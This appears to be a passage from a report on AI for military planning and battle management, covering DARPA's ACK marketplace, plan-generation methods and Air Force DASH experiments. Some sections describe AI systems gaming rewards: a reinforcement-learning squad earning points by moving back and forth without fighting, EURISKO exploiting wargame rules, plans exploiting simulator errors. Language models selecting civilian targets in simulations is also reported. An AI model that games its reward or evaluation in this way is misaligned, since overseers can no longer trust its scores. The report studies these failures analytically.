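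DARPA had already planned something similar for RSPACE, a program for planning air operations when communications fail. DARPA's February 2018 budget request, *PE 0603766E* (2018), scheduled work on "market-based resource prioritization technology" for 2019. DARPA invited proposals for ACK on July 20, 2018, according to HigherGov's *Adapting Cross-Domain Kill-webs (ACK)* (2018). By March 2019, RSPACE's plans no longer included the market work, according to DARPA's *PE 0603766E* (2019). The market idea may have moved from RSPACE to ACK, but the budget requests do not connect them.

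### What commanders cannot see, price or compare

DARPA named three difficulties that ACK had to overcome. One is that once a mission is under way, commanders know little about what forces in other domains could do for them or how much capacity those forces have left. An Army brigade under rocket fire knows its own artillery well but may not know that a Navy jet with two spare bombs is ten minutes away.

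Pricing a request is also hard because each domain has its own missions and its own authority over its forces. If the jet leaves its patrol to help the brigade, the price has to reflect the fuel and bomb it uses and whatever happens on the patrol route while it is gone. The brigade can't judge how much the jet's commander would be giving up, and the commander doesn't know how badly the brigade needs help.

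A commander with several offers must still quickly compare different kinds of support. The options might be a bomb in ten minutes, a scarce missile in four minutes, or a jammer that cuts the rocket crews' radio links for half an hour.

### From a request to a ranked list

DARPA's design has a "Capability Marketplace" in which "Virtual Liaisons" connect consumers, who need an effect, with suppliers, who can produce one. The Virtual Liaisons are named after the liaison officers whom services post to each other's headquarters to explain what their own side can do and pass requests back to it. DARPA has described the parts of the software but not every step, so the following account is the most natural reading of how the parts fit together.

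A commander states the desired effect, such as keeping a certain radar off the air from 10:00 to 10:20, without naming a weapon. The virtual liaisons send the request to organizations that might help, and those that can reply with an offer and its cost. The software then joins compatible offers into complete kill chains, perhaps a satellite to locate the radar, a ship to fire at it and a drone to check the result. It ranks these chains, and the commander picks one.

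DARPA's Tim Grayson told a conference in June 2020 that an available asset "raises its hand" in the system. The aim was to find a "good enough" option, C4ISRNET reported. Grayson said the consumer does not have to know how the supplier will do the job.

Suppliers may also want to keep their methods secret. A cyber unit could offer a 70% chance of shutting the radar down for 20 minutes without saying how it got into the enemy's network. DARPA wrote that offering effects this way would help protect sensitive capabilities.

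ACK does not plan routes. DARPA left that to a separate program, ASTARTE. An aircraft or missile may have to cross airspace that other forces or countries are using, so an offer that looks good in the marketplace can still fail because no route is clear in time.

DARPA was also still looking for the right "bid and offer language," the set of statements that consumers and suppliers can make. Suppose a fighter can reach a target only if a tanker refuels it on the way. If suppliers can offer only single items, the software may give the fighter to one commander and the tanker to another, leaving the fighter unable to reach the target. Letting suppliers offer packages avoids this, but ten assets can form 1,023 packages. Choosing the best compatible set of package offers is, in the worst case, as hard as weapon-target assignment.

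### When the cheapest offer blocks a better plan

In this illustration, an Army brigade wants a radar silenced and a Navy ship wants a missile boat stopped. Three suppliers reply, and each can do only one job. The costs are in points that combine fuel, munitions, risk and neglected missions.

| Supplier | Silence the radar | Stop the boat |
|---|---|---|
| Fighter | 2 | 4 |
| Missile battery | 3 | 12 |
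| Jamming drone | 6 | no offer |

The battery charges 12 for the boat because it would have to use its last anti-ship missile.

If the brigade's request comes in first and the software accepts the lowest offer, the fighter goes to the radar for 2 points. Only the battery can then stop the boat, which brings the total to 14. The best plan sends the battery's fire to the radar and the fighter to the boat, for a total of 7. Even accepting the highest offer for the radar, the drone's, leads to a better total (10) than accepting the lowest.

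The software can find the best plan only if it has both requests before it commits the fighter, or is allowed to reassign the fighter afterwards. It could collect requests for a minute and then decide on them together, but a ship with a missile boat closing in may not have that long. Reassignment avoids the wait, as long as the fighter has not yet fired or flown too far in the wrong direction.

A price can coordinate the two commanders instead. Using the fighter rather than the battery saves the brigade 1 point and the ship 8. If the marketplace adds a rising surcharge to the fighter, the brigade switches to the battery once the surcharge passes 1, while the ship keeps the fighter until it reaches 8. Any surcharge between 1 and 8 therefore produces the best plan, and neither commander has to know about the other's request.

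### Auctions and the contract net

Grayson said that ACK used e-commerce tools and online auction technology, and DARPA wrote about adapting commercial solutions. Neither named a particular method, so the parallels between ACK and published research on market methods are based only on resemblance.

The closest parallel is the contract net protocol, which the computer scientist Reid Smith published in 1980 and demonstrated on a distributed sensing problem. A program called the manager announces a task to other programs. Those able to do it send bids, and the manager awards the contract to one of them. The winner can then announce parts of the job as new tasks. ACK follows nearly the same sequence, with the commander as the manager and the other services' units as the bidders. It can also go wrong in the same way, because a manager that awards each task as it comes up may assign the fighter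 to the radar.

The rising surcharge resembles the auction algorithm that Dimitri Bertsekas introduced in 1979 for assigning people to jobs. Bidders raise the prices of the items they want until nobody would rather have a different one. When each bidder needs one item, the resulting assignment is the best possible or very close to it. That guarantee no longer holds when a bidder needs a package, such as a fighter and a tanker.

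In both methods, and in the auction by Mammadov and colleagues for units that have lost their central computer, the bidders are programs that share a goal. But ACK's suppliers are organizations with their own missions, which raises problems that economists study more than engineers do.

### What a price means without money

Nobody pays for the fighter, so a cost of 4 means only what the people or programs that set it intend. In principle, it should measure what the rest of the force loses when the fighter leaves its current mission. The services can compare costs only if their points are the same size. If the battery's service used points half as large as everyone else's, its offer for the radar would be 6 instead of 3. The battery would then tie with the drone, although it would really cost half as much.

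Some markets work without money. In 2005, the US food bank network now called Feeding America began giving its members an artificial currency to bid for truckloads of donated food. The currency has value because a food bank that spends it on cereal has less left for potatoes. Military units could get similar budgets, and a commander who spent heavily on a minor request would have less for the next one.

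Unlike a food bank that runs out of currency, a battalion that has spent its credits may be unable to wait, because it may be about to lose a battle. A joint commander would therefore have to be able to grant it more. The prices would then mostly reflect the commander's priorities. That is a reasonable use for them, but headquarters would still have to decide how much each mission matters, because the software can apply that judgment to thousands of options but has no independent way of making it.

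### Reasons to misstate a cost

A commander answers for their own unit's mission and may get little credit for helping another service. The battery's commander could avoid the job by quoting 7 for the radar instead of the true 3. The software would then choose the drone, and the force would spend 10 points on the two jobs instead of 7. A service that wants to prove its worth might instead quote too low a cost or too high a chance of success. Consumers are also tempted to describe every request as urgent.

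Economists have a partial answer, which goes back to a 1961 paper by William Vickrey: make each supplier's payment depend on the other suppliers' offers. In the example, the battery gets the radar job if it quotes less than 6 credits, because above that the drone is cheaper. The marketplace therefore pays the battery 6 credits, whatever it quotes below that. An honest quote of 3 earns it a surplus of 3. A higher quote can't increase the payment and may lose the job.

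This requires a large supply of credits that units want. By the same rule, the fighter would receive 15 credits for stopping the boat, which is the 18 credits the two jobs would cost without the fighter minus the 3 that the battery's work on the radar costs in the best plan. The marketplace would pay out 21 credits for work that costs 7. The rule also fails if suppliers agree on their quotes beforehand.

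A simpler remedy, which ordinary markets lack, is for a commander above both units to order them to be honest and check later. Software could also calculate costs itself from fuel levels, positions and the current plan, leaving units less to misstate. But both remedies require someone to examine how a supplier would produce an effect, and ACK lets suppliers hide that. A cyber unit that won't describe its method can't easily prove that using it would cost 8 points instead of 3. Of the objections to the market idea, this conflict between secrecy and checking seems the hardest to answer.

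Secrecy can also weaken the redundancy a kill web is supposed to provide. A commander might accept offers from two suppliers in case one fails, without knowing that both depend on the same satellite. A virtual liaison with access to both suppliers' details could warn the commander of a shared dependency without revealing what it is. In its description, DARPA does not say whether ACK's liaisons did this.

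### Stale offers and crowded networks

An offer stays valid for only a limited time. A fighter flying at 250 meters per second covers 75 kilometers in five minutes, and it may also burn the fuel it needs for the job or get new orders. If a plan depends on four offers, and each has a 90% chance of still being valid when the commander accepts, the chance that all four are valid is about 66%, assuming they lapse independently.

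Suppliers can put an expiry time on each offer or hold the asset until the commander decides. Holding makes the plan reliable, but an aircraft held for one request is unavailable for others, even though most offers are not accepted. Short holds with fast replanning are probably the best compromise when the network allows it.

The network may be too slow for every supplier to answer every request. Suppose 50 commanders each send a request to 200 suppliers, and each supplier answers every request with a one-kilobyte offer. Those 10,000 offers total 80 million bits and would take more than 13 minutes to send over a shared radio link carrying 100 kilobits per second. The fighter in the example would have moved 200 kilometers by then. If the liaisons already have a rough record of what each supplier has and forward each request to only the five most likely ones, sending the offers takes 20 seconds.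 Narrowing the search this way may be a large part of the liaisons' purpose, but their information has to be recent enough that they don't skip the best supplier.

DARPA said it still had to assess bandwidth, processing and the size of the marketplace, among other things, and it has published no figures for any of these three. Assets can also offer network capacity through ACK. In Grayson's account, an asset could offer some of its bandwidth to a soldier with an immediate need.

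### BAE Systems' request service

In December 2019 DARPA gave BAE Systems a $3.1 million contract under ACK to develop the Multi-domain Adaptive Request Service, or MARS, according to Martin (2019). Carnegie Mellon University and the company Uncharted Software joined the work. Munoz reported in *DARPA awards BAE Systems development deal for AI-enhanced battle management tools* that the first phase was due to last 12 months. MARS was to find the available assets in every domain automatically and show on a visual interface the costs and benefits of using each one. At the time, people did much of that work by hand.

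During a live exercise in Phase 1, MARS used data feeds to track the status of planned tasks and generated options for fitting new tasks into the plan. BAE Systems said the software could adapt a plan with hundreds of missions in "fractions of a second per target added," but did not name the exercise. It may have been the 2020 ABMS exercise, which fell within the planned 12 months. Highnam (2021) told a Senate subcommittee in *Defense Innovation and Research* that ACK advised an air commander in the ABMS exercise.

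Software that replans in under a second can replace a lapsed offer almost at once, but it does not reduce the time suppliers take to answer. Its speed is also not evidence that the plans are good. In the example, the fighter went to the wrong job because the software handled one request at a time, and a program that adds targets one at a time could make the same mistake however fast it runs. BAE did not say whether MARS revises its earlier choices, or how its plans compare with the best possible plans or with those of human planners.

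The company's account also does not mention bids, offers or prices. It describes a fast replanning program that tracks tasks and weighs costs, which would be useful with or without a market. DARPA wrote of comparing "different technical approaches," so other teams may have worked on the bidding, but it did not name any.

On August 31, 2021, BAE Systems announced a $6.5 million Phase 2 contract to make MARS work on a larger scale. The two awards total $9.6 million, less than a tenth of what DARPA spent on SoSITE. The program was to end with a full-scale demonstration in an operationally realistic setting, according to Shephard Media's *BAE Systems continues ACK work*. Neither BAE nor Shephard gave a date for the demonstration, and it is unclear whether it took place. BAE also did not name any service that had agreed to adopt the software.

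In 2023, five years after the call for ACK proposals, DARPA evidently still considered the problem unsolved, because its Adaptive Capabilities Office asked companies for "new, innovative methods for creating and adapting" kill webs in a notice carried by SAM Daily (2023).

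## How machines generate courses of action

A commander might use a marketplace like ACK's to obtain two fighters, a tanker and a bomber. The commander then needs a course of action (COA), or plan, for using them together.

In *COA-GPT*, Goecks and Waytowich (2024) asked a language model for plans, each with a name, a short summary of the strategy and a command for every friendly unit. Each plan also had to be feasible with the time, space and resources available, acceptable in losses and risk, suitable for the mission, and distinguishable from the other plans. The last requirement matters because a commander could otherwise be choosing among versions of the same attack.

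### Why planning is harder than pairing

Suppose the bomber has to destroy a bridge that a radar-guided missile battery protects. The two fighters can suppress the radar for ten minutes, but they need fuel first. The tanker refuels one aircraft at a time, taking six minutes for each, and the flight to the radar takes 20 minutes. If refueling starts at 10:00, the fighters attack together at 10:32, and the bomber has to reach the bridge between then and 10:42. If it arrives at 10:30, the missile battery can still fire on it, even though the plan pairs every aircraft with the right target.

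A weapon-assignment solver can ignore most of this because it handles one salvo, or a few rounds, against a fixed list of targets. In a plan, each action changes what is possible afterwards. Ten tasks can be done in more than 3.6 million different orders, even before anyone sets their times. The enemy also reacts. For example, the battery's crew might switch the radar off when the fighters appear and wait for the bomber.

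Planning software uses four main families of method: search, reinforcement learning, game theory and language models. Many programs combine them.

### Search and constraint-based planning

A search program needs a starting situation, a list of possible actions with their requirements and effects, and a way to score results. It works out the situation each action would produce, then does the same from each new situation, creating a branching tree. It outputs the best sequence of actions it has found.

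Here is a small tree for a strike that must happen by 10:20. Each score is an estimated chance of success, and the program rates each plan by its score against the enemy's best reply.

| Plan | Enemy keeps radar on | Enemy switches radar off and waits | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppress the radar, then strike | 70% | 55% | Keep, worst case 55% |
| Strike directly | 30% | not simulated | Prune |
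| Refuel, then strike from the south | not simulated | not simulated | Prune, arrives at 10:25 |

The direct strike's worst case can't be above 30%, so the program doesn't need to simulate the other reply. It rejects the southern route without any simulation because the aircraft would arrive too late. Constraint-based planners rely heavily on this second kind of pruning. They treat deadlines, fuel and support as rules and look for a schedule that breaks none of them.

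In an experiment published in 2002, Alexander Kott and colleagues tested a planner of this type, called CADET, on brigade battles from Army exercises. Human staffs had spent about 16 person-hours on each detailed plan. CADET took less than two minutes, and a retired officer then spent about 20 minutes lightly editing the result. Military judges graded both sets of plans, and the difference in grades was not statistically significant. Both the staffs and CADET started from a commander's sketch, so the experiment tested only how well CADET could fill in the details of an existing idea.

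Inventing plans requires searching a much larger tree. If ten units each have five options, there are about 9.8 million combinations for the first move and nearly 10¹⁴ for the first two. Black (2024), in *Mastering the Digital Art of War*, argues that this growth makes conventional search less viable in combat simulations.

Monte Carlo tree search reduces the work by sampling. The program selects a promising branch, adds a new move to it, plays the rest of the battle with random moves, and uses the result to update the scores along the branch. It repeats this many times. As *Monte Carlo Tree Search Based Tactical Maneuvering* (2020) explains, the program needs only a simulator it can run, not a full description of the probabilities inside it. But random play undervalues plans that depend on precise follow-up. If a feint works only if five correct moves follow it, and random play has a one-in-ten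 chance of choosing each, only about one simulation in 100,000 will show the feint's value.

DARPA's Deep Green program, begun in 2008, tried to keep a tree of possible futures up to date during a battle. A commander would sketch options on a map, and a simulator would work out how each option might unfold against different enemy actions. Other software would compare incoming reports with the predicted futures to estimate which were becoming more likely. The staff could then plan for the likelier futures and drop the rest.

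The same problem of scale led to the Strategic Chaos Engine for Planning, Tactics, Experimentation and Resiliency (SCEPTER), for which DARPA invited proposals in January 2022, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA SCEPTER project seeks to develop battle planning for complex military engagements* (2022). Breaking Defense's *3 ways DARPA aims to tame ‘strategic chaos’ with AI* (2023) describes how three contractors tried to shrink the tree:

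- Charles River Analytics combined rules of thumb from human experts with rules that software learns from data.
- Parallax Advanced Research had experts draw a battle as a flowchart of events and plausible responses. A retired Air Force master sergeant drew one with almost a thousand events.
- BAE Systems ran detailed military simulators, then trained a simpler and faster model to reproduce their main results.

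According to DARPA's *SCEPTER*, the software explores scenarios with up to 10,000 agents at 10,000 to 100,000 times real speed. At those speeds, a six-hour battle would take between 0.2 and 2 seconds. Even at the faster rate, a single computer would need about 24 days to try those 9.8 million opening moves once each, so it would still need to prune the search.

Pruning and simplification can also make these methods go wrong. The program will never find a plan that starts with a response missing from the flowchart. A simplified model may leave out a detail, such as how long a launcher takes to reload, that decides the battle. BAE's Marco Pravia acknowledged that experts have to judge which details are safe to drop. DARPA's safeguard is to run the few best plans in detailed simulators and then have people review them. DARPA gives no figures comparing SCEPTER's plans with those of human staffs.

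### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a program practices in a simulator and gets numerical rewards based on the results. It starts with more or less random actions and gradually favors those that lead to higher total rewards. The output is a policy, a rule that gives an action for every situation. Someone still has to run the policy in the simulator to see what plan it produces.

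Designers have to express the commander's goal as a reward, and small numbers can matter a great deal. Corbett (2026), in *AGAMOTTO*, reports an attempt at the Army Cyber Institute to generate plans for small-unit leaders. A simulated squad of about ten soldiers had to destroy an enemy squad in a copy of Razish, a mock village at the Army's training center in California. These were the rewards:

| Event | Reward |
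|---|---|
| Enemy squad destroyed | +5 |
| Friendly squad destroyed | −5 |
| One enemy soldier killed | +0.45 |
| One friendly soldier killed | −0.50 |
| Decision that brings the squad closer to the enemy | +0.002 |
| Decision that takes it farther away | −0.0008 |
| Collision with an obstacle | −0.002 |

Corbett wanted results within six hours on a desktop computer costing $4,000 to $5,000. Training took 3.8 hours. The average reward settled at 7.75 per run, but the squad killed no one and lost no members.

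According to Corbett, the program settled too early on a policy that was better than its close alternatives but not the best overall. The reward table suggests why that policy scored well. With no enemy killed, the only positive reward is for moving closer, so the squad must have collected it at least 3,875 times in an average run. Killing ten enemies and destroying their squad earns 9.5, but the run then ends. If the squad makes a decision at each of the 5,000 steps a run allows, moving closer at every step earns 10 without a fight. Moving back and forth also produces a net gain, because a step forward earns more than a step back loses.

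Corbett tried four variations. The one with the highest average reward, 8.66, also killed nobody and never won, but a developer who looked only at the reward curve would have picked it. The one without rewards for individual deaths averaged only 2.04, but on average it killed one enemy soldier and lost half a friendly soldier per run. Its rewards are not directly comparable with the others because it had fewer ways to earn them.

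Corbett now proposes to start from the leader's plan. One candidate method, which Corbett had not yet tested, is advantage-weighted actor-critic. It imitates that plan but gives more weight to actions that did better than expected.

In *A Hierarchical Hybrid AI Approach*, Black and Darken (2025) had more success by giving the learning program less to decide. They used Atlatl, a simple combat simulator with a board of 100 hexagons and six or nine units on each side. A learned "manager" chose an area for each group of three units, and written rules controlled how the units moved and fought. Scores were based on damage and control of cities, and every player faced the same rule-based opponent.

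| Player | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Learned manager with rule-based units | 490 |
| Rules only | −1 |
| Learned control of every unit | −603 |

These are averages over five training runs, each tested in 100,000 games. The hybrid beat the rules in all five, although its mean score ranged from 13 to 692. Black and Darken tested each version in the scenarios and against the opponent used to train it, so the results don't show how it would do in an unfamiliar battle.

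### When plans exploit the simulator

Atlatl also stops after a fixed number of turns, an artificial limit that a learning program could exploit. A unit that takes a foolish risk on the last turn may never suffer for it. Black and Darken found that adding a 25-point bonus at the end discouraged units from moving into enemy range on the final turn.

Douglas Lenat's EURISKO, an older program, exploited the rules of a wargame more thoroughly. It designed fleets for a national tournament of the science-fiction game Traveller and won in 1981 and 1982. Lenat reported that one of its tactics was to destroy its own damaged ships, because under the rules they slowed the rest of the fleet. This worked in the game but would be a bad tactic for a real navy.

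Errors in a combat simulator are harder to recognize. In the Razish simulation, soldiers cannot take cover in buildings, so a squad trained there could learn to cross a street that a rifleman in a real village would fire on from a window.

Random simulator errors can also inflate a plan's score, even when no program seeks them out. Suppose 1,000 plans each have a true success rate of 50%, and the simulator's estimates are off by random amounts with a standard deviation of five percentage points. The highest-scoring plan will seem to succeed about 66% of the time, compared with about 58% on average if there were only ten plans. Faster search, by testing more plans, therefore makes the top plan's score less trustworthy unless the simulator also improves. DARPA's second check in a detailed simulator helps, as long as the two simulators don't share the same error.

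### Game theory

The first search example assumed that the enemy would see the plan before replying. In practice, each side often has to commit without knowing the other's choice. Game theory deals with this case. Its input is a set of plans for each side and a score for every combination, and its output can be a mixed strategy, which gives the probability of using each plan.

Suppose an attacker can go north or south, and a defender can reinforce only one side. The table gives the attacker's chance of success.

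| | Enemy defends north | Enemy defends south |
|---|---|---|
| Attack north | 30% | 90% |
| Attack south | 70% | 40% |

If the staff expects the enemy to defend the south, its best plan is to attack north, with a 90% chance of success. But an enemy who anticipates this will defend the north, and the chance drops to 30%. Attacking south succeeds 70% of the time against a northern defense and 40% against a southern one, so no single plan guarantees more than a 40% chance. The attacker can guarantee 56.7% by choosing at random, going north one time in three. The chance of success is then ⅓ × 30% + ⅔ × 70% = 56.7% against a northern defense and ⅓ × 90% + ⅔ × 40% = 56.7% against a southern one.

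The mixed strategy is insurance, and good intelligence can make it unnecessary. If the staff is 80% sure the enemy will defend the south, and the enemy can't predict the attack, attacking in the north succeeds 78% of the time.

Real battles have too many possible plans to list in a complete table. The double-oracle method, which McMahan and colleagues published in 2003, starts with a few plans for each side and finds the best mixed strategies using only those. It then searches for each side's best reply to the other's current mix, adds any reply that improves the result, and solves the larger game. The 2003 paper's running example was a robot planning its route while an opponent placed sensors to detect it. *The Hidden Game Problem* (2025) traces a family of later techniques to this method.

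In the north-south game, the defender's best mix is to defend the north five times in nine. Suppose the search now finds a third attack, by sea, that succeeds 65% of the time against a northern defense and 55% against a southern one. It averages 60.6% against the defender's current mix, above the current 56.7%, so the program adds it. The attacker now does best by attacking by sea six times in seven, in the north once in seven, and never in the south, which raises the guaranteed success rate to 60%. The method stops when neither side can find a better reply.

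Finding the best reply is itself a planning problem. Policy-space response oracles, a widely used version of the method, train a reinforcement-learning program for each reply, which can take millions or billions of simulated games, according to *Code-Space Response Oracles* (2026). That paper instead has a language model write the replies as readable code. *CyGym* (2025) addresses the large number of possible actions. In its cyberdefense game, a player can act on any subset of the devices in a network, and 30 devices have about a billion subsets.

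DeepMind's AlphaStar is the best-known demonstration that developing a population of strategies can work in a complicated war game. DeepMind trained a league of StarCraft II programs for 44 days, including some trained only to exploit weaknesses in the others. In 2019 AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of officially ranked human players. But StarCraft II has the same rules and victory conditions for both sides, and programs can play it as many times as computing resources allow.

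The table of scores may be wrong in a war because the enemy's goals differ from the ones it assumes. A defender willing to lose the southern position to gain time will not behave as the north-south game predicts. The Air Force plans to use the same planning tools for its own side and for the simulated enemy in wargames. In Losey (2026), *How AI Will Change the Way the Air Force Does Wargames*, Eliahu Niewood, who directs the department's studies and analysis, warned that "adversaries may think differently than we do." If the software playing the enemy has American assumptions built in, the best reply it finds will be the one an American would choose.

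### Language models that draft plans

Unlike the other methods, a language model can work directly from a written order, excerpts from doctrine, and a commander's description of what the operation should achieve. It drafts a plan in words or in a format a simulator can run, and the commander can ask for changes in ordinary language.

Goecks and Waytowich of the Army Research Laboratory built COA-GPT on GPT-4 Turbo, a 2023 model. They gave the model short doctrinal descriptions of attacks and defenses, a map with four bridges, and the position of every unit. The mission was to move 16 units across a river and destroy 17 enemy units in a modified version of StarCraft II. The attackers earned 10 points for each unit that advanced over a bridge and each enemy unit destroyed, and lost 10 for each retreat and each friendly unit lost.

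The language model produced plans in seconds. Its main competitor, a reinforcement-learning program, had trained on 112,000 simulated battles. Across 50 test battles, the language model's text-only version had a higher average score than every learning program. After two rounds of human feedback, the best version came within 3.4% of a human expert's mean score.

The model's plans also lost more friendly units than the other methods did. Goecks and Waytowich suggest this was because each unit got one order at the start, while the expert and the learning programs could adjust throughout the battle. The score only partly reflected these losses, because a unit gained as many points for crossing a bridge as it lost for being destroyed. Much of the tactical thinking came from the feedback, which included instructions to send both friendly aviation units against the enemy's aircraft, and to split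 most of the force into two groups and attack the artillery. The enemy stayed in fixed defensive positions, apart from one aircraft on a set patrol.

*IFPV* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) divides the work among several programs. One proposes routes, another estimates each route's losses and chance of success, and a language model writes a timed plan for bombers and fighters. A rule checker then sends any violations, such as using more ammunition than an aircraft carries, back to the planner for repair. The finished plan runs in a two-dimensional air-combat simulator against an opponent that predicts where the aircraft will go.

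| Planner | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Divided planner with rule checker | 61% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 49% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 49% |
| GLM-5 | 13% |
| Qwen3-Max-Thinking | 3% |

The divided planner lost 0.84 aircraft per battle, slightly more than Gemini's 0.75. The spread among the other models suggests that a plan's fluency is poor evidence that it will work. A checker catches only the errors its rules cover, so a plan can stay within every fuel and ammunition limit and still send the bombers into a trap.

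The Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's office for buying commercial technology, is applying language models to much larger plans in its Thunderforge project. DefenseScoop (2025) reported that the unit chose Scale AI in March 2025 to lead the work, with Anduril's Lattice software and Microsoft's language models. The first users were the commands for the Indo-Pacific and Europe. The contract announcement, which MeriTalk quotes, describes AI agents that simulate wargames and "refine proposed courses of action."

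By October 2026 both commands were using it, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of material in Breaking Defense. The summary reports that planning teams completed mission analysis 36% faster in independent tests, with results at least as good as those of control groups, but it does not name the organization that ran the tests. The same figure appears in Scale AI's *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*, a sponsored page promoting the company's eBook, so it should count as a vendor's claim. Mission analysis is an early step in planning, when a staff works out what its orders require before it develops courses of action, and doing it faster doesn't necessarily lead to a better plan.

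Other Army experience suggests that language models help most with this early work. In one comparison in Small Wars Journal, a human staff took about five hours to do mission analysis, while a team of AI agents took two, including setup. The agents also wrote clearer problem and mission statements. According to a Modern War Institute account of a brigade exercise, AI was most valuable for clerical planning tasks that needed little conceptual judgment, such as extracting deadlines and constraints from a higher headquarters' order.

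### Judging the plans

A simulator can score thousands of plans, but the score depends on the simulated enemy. Huang and colleagues ran Qwen's plans for their easier scenario against three opponents. The plans succeeded 7% of the time against a basic opponent, 67% against one controlled by GLM-5, and 4% against the opponent that predicts movements. The results against GLM-5 are consistent with only three battles, so the 67% may mean two wins out of three. A developer who tested only against GLM-5 could still have mistaken weak plans for good ones.

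The score also depends on how designers weigh success against losses. Huang and colleagues start with the success rate and subtract penalties for losses, ammunition use and departures from the planned route. Suppose plan A succeeds 70% of the time with a penalty of 0.5, and plan B succeeds 60% of the time with a penalty of 0.2. If the penalty has a weight of 0.2, A scores higher, by 0.60 to 0.56. Raising the weight to 0.5 puts B ahead by 0.50 to 0.45.

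Planning programs can leave some harms out of the scores they give to courses of action. *WARBENCH* (2026) criticizes planners that optimize only for enemy casualties or captured ground, and calls for tests of legal and ethical limits as well. In Drinkall (2025), *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, language models chose targets in simulated conflicts. Llama 3.1 selected an average of 3.47 civilian targets per simulation, and Gemini 2.5 selected 0.90. That difference would not affect the score in a planning program that gives civilian harm no weight.

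Experts can notice problems that a simulator leaves out, such as a route that no pilot would accept. But they often judge whether a plan could work, which is a lower standard than whether it is the best available. *The Machine Staff* (Richards and Arrington, 2026) reports that in a 2025 Air Force experiment, one operator considered AI plans rated 97% viable only an "80 percent solution." Experts may also reject a good plan because it is unfamiliar. This could be a problem for SCEPTER, which is supposed to find surprising plans but relies on military planners to judge whether they are useful.

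Outcomes are the most direct evidence of a planner's quality, but chance can make a good plan fail or let a bad one succeed because the enemy made a mistake. By the usual statistical standards, testers would need about 265 battles with each planner to tell one that succeeds 61% of the time from one that succeeds 49% of the time. A simulator can run that many in minutes, while a live exercise might provide only a handful.

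## Experiments with human battle managers, 2025-2026

Between spring 2025 and summer 2026, the Air Force ran five experiments that compared battle managers using AI tools with those working without them. Four were Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). The other, MASH, chained several tools together. Each time, programmers spent about two weeks in Las Vegas building software alongside the crews who would use it, and the crews tried it in a simulated battle.

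### The Transformational Model

The experiments tested functions from the Transformational Model for Decision Advantage, which the Air Force developed in 2022. According to DefenseScoop's *Air Force putting AI-based model for battle management decisions through its paces*, the model divides command and control into 52 decisions and lists the information each one requires. Thirteen belong to battle management, and the rest to command, planning and analysis. The model describes decisions and is not software, although some press reports have called it an AI.

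Col. Jonathan Zall led much of the work. FedScoop's *Air Force develops new model for battle management* reported that analysts who had watched Air Force headquarters in the Pacific and Europe could describe how the staffs worked but could not tell whether they worked well. Zall's team therefore tried to set out what any battle manager must decide, regardless of unit or procedures. The team derived the 13 functions from a few assumptions listed in the U.S. Air Force's *Request for Information (RFI) for Transformational Model* (2025), including that the situation changes over time, information is incomplete, and resources are limited.

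Brig. Gen. Jeff Valenzia, who oversaw the team, told FedScoop that "we have to prove it still." The model can also help the Air Force buy software, because the service can ask companies for a program that makes one particular decision and then measure how well the program makes it.

The experiments covered three functions, each of which uses the output of the one before:

- Perceive Actionable Entity works out what a force could do about something in the battle, such as an enemy radar or a friendly aircraft short of fuel. It considers which actions are possible, desirable and permitted, and when. Its output is a list of effects, each with a time window and any limits set by the rules of engagement. An effect is a change of state. An Air Force official gave Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment* the example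 of turning a tank into a "non-tank."
- Match Effectors ranks the weapons and other capabilities that could produce each effect.
- Generate Battle Courses of Action adds the support that the chosen effector needs. The solicitation for DASH 3, copied by BidNet Direct, asks for a "web of events" that also covers where every participant ends up afterwards.

Suppose an enemy missile launcher will stay where it is until 10:40, and a civilian convoy will be passing it until 10:15. The first function might produce "destroy the launcher between 10:15 and 10:40" and "jam the launcher's radio link before 10:40." The second might rank a bomber first for destroying the launcher and a ship's missile second. The third would add a tanker, a jammer, a satellite pass and a route home to the bomber's attack.

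### DASH 1: what can be done about a target

The Air Force scheduled DASH 1 for March 31 to April 11, 2025, to test the first function. Four company teams and one military team took part, with battle managers from the United States and Canada. On the first day the developers watched a crew work through a scenario with its usual tools. They then had about a week to write software before the final runs.

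Henley (2025), in *Air Force Pioneers Human-Machine Teaming*, reported the Air Force's initial finding that, with the tools, average decision time fell by a factor of seven. The software responded to more than twice as many problems as the crews had alone and produced three times as many valid solutions, or at most one and a half times as many per problem. Col. Christopher Cannon, who then led the ABMS team, said machine errors were "on par with human error."

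The announcement does not give the times, the number of problems or the error rates. A seven-fold reduction could be from 14 minutes to two or from 70 seconds to ten, and those savings would have very different effects in a battle.

Practice may also account for some of the improvement. The crews worked first without the software and then with it, on similar but not identical scenarios. In between, they helped the developers think through the same decisions, so they would probably have been faster the second time even without the software. Practice alone is unlikely to make trained people seven times as fast, but measuring its effect would have required another run without the software at the end.

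### DASH 2: which effector fits

DASH 2 followed in July 2025, with six company teams and one military team working on Match Effectors. The crews directed aircraft assigned to enter enemy territory, attack and leave. In 45-minute practice runs, they could also call on Army missile defense batteries, Navy destroyers, satellites and cyber tools. The software gave them a ranked list of options, often with reasons.

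The software produced recommendations in under ten seconds and offered 30 times as many options as people working alone, according to the U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy*. Two companies' tools each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour.

Reports differ on how much faster the software was. Ohlund, who had taken over the ABMS team, said it was 16 times faster in DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*. In the same article, a battle manager said the unaided process took about ten minutes. Maj. Gen. Robert Claude, a Space Force officer on the ABMS team, told reporters that people made three plans in about 16 minutes while the software made ten in about eight seconds. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans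 can* (2025) calculated a 400-fold difference from Claude's figures.

| Basis for the comparison | People | Software | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ohlund's statement | not given | not given | 16 times |
| Battle manager's estimate and the official machine time | about 10 minutes | under 10 seconds | over 60 times |
| Claude, time for a set of plans | 16 minutes | 8 seconds | 120 times |
| Claude, time per plan | 5.3 minutes | 0.8 seconds | 400 times |

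The lowest figure may include the time people took to read and choose. If people needed 16 minutes unaided, a sixteen-fold improvement would leave one minute, which is plausible for reading a ranked list. But Ohlund attributed the sixteen-fold figure to the machines' recommendations, so this explanation is only a guess. The counts of options also disagree, since Claude's ten plans against three is about a three-fold increase and the official figure is thirty-fold.

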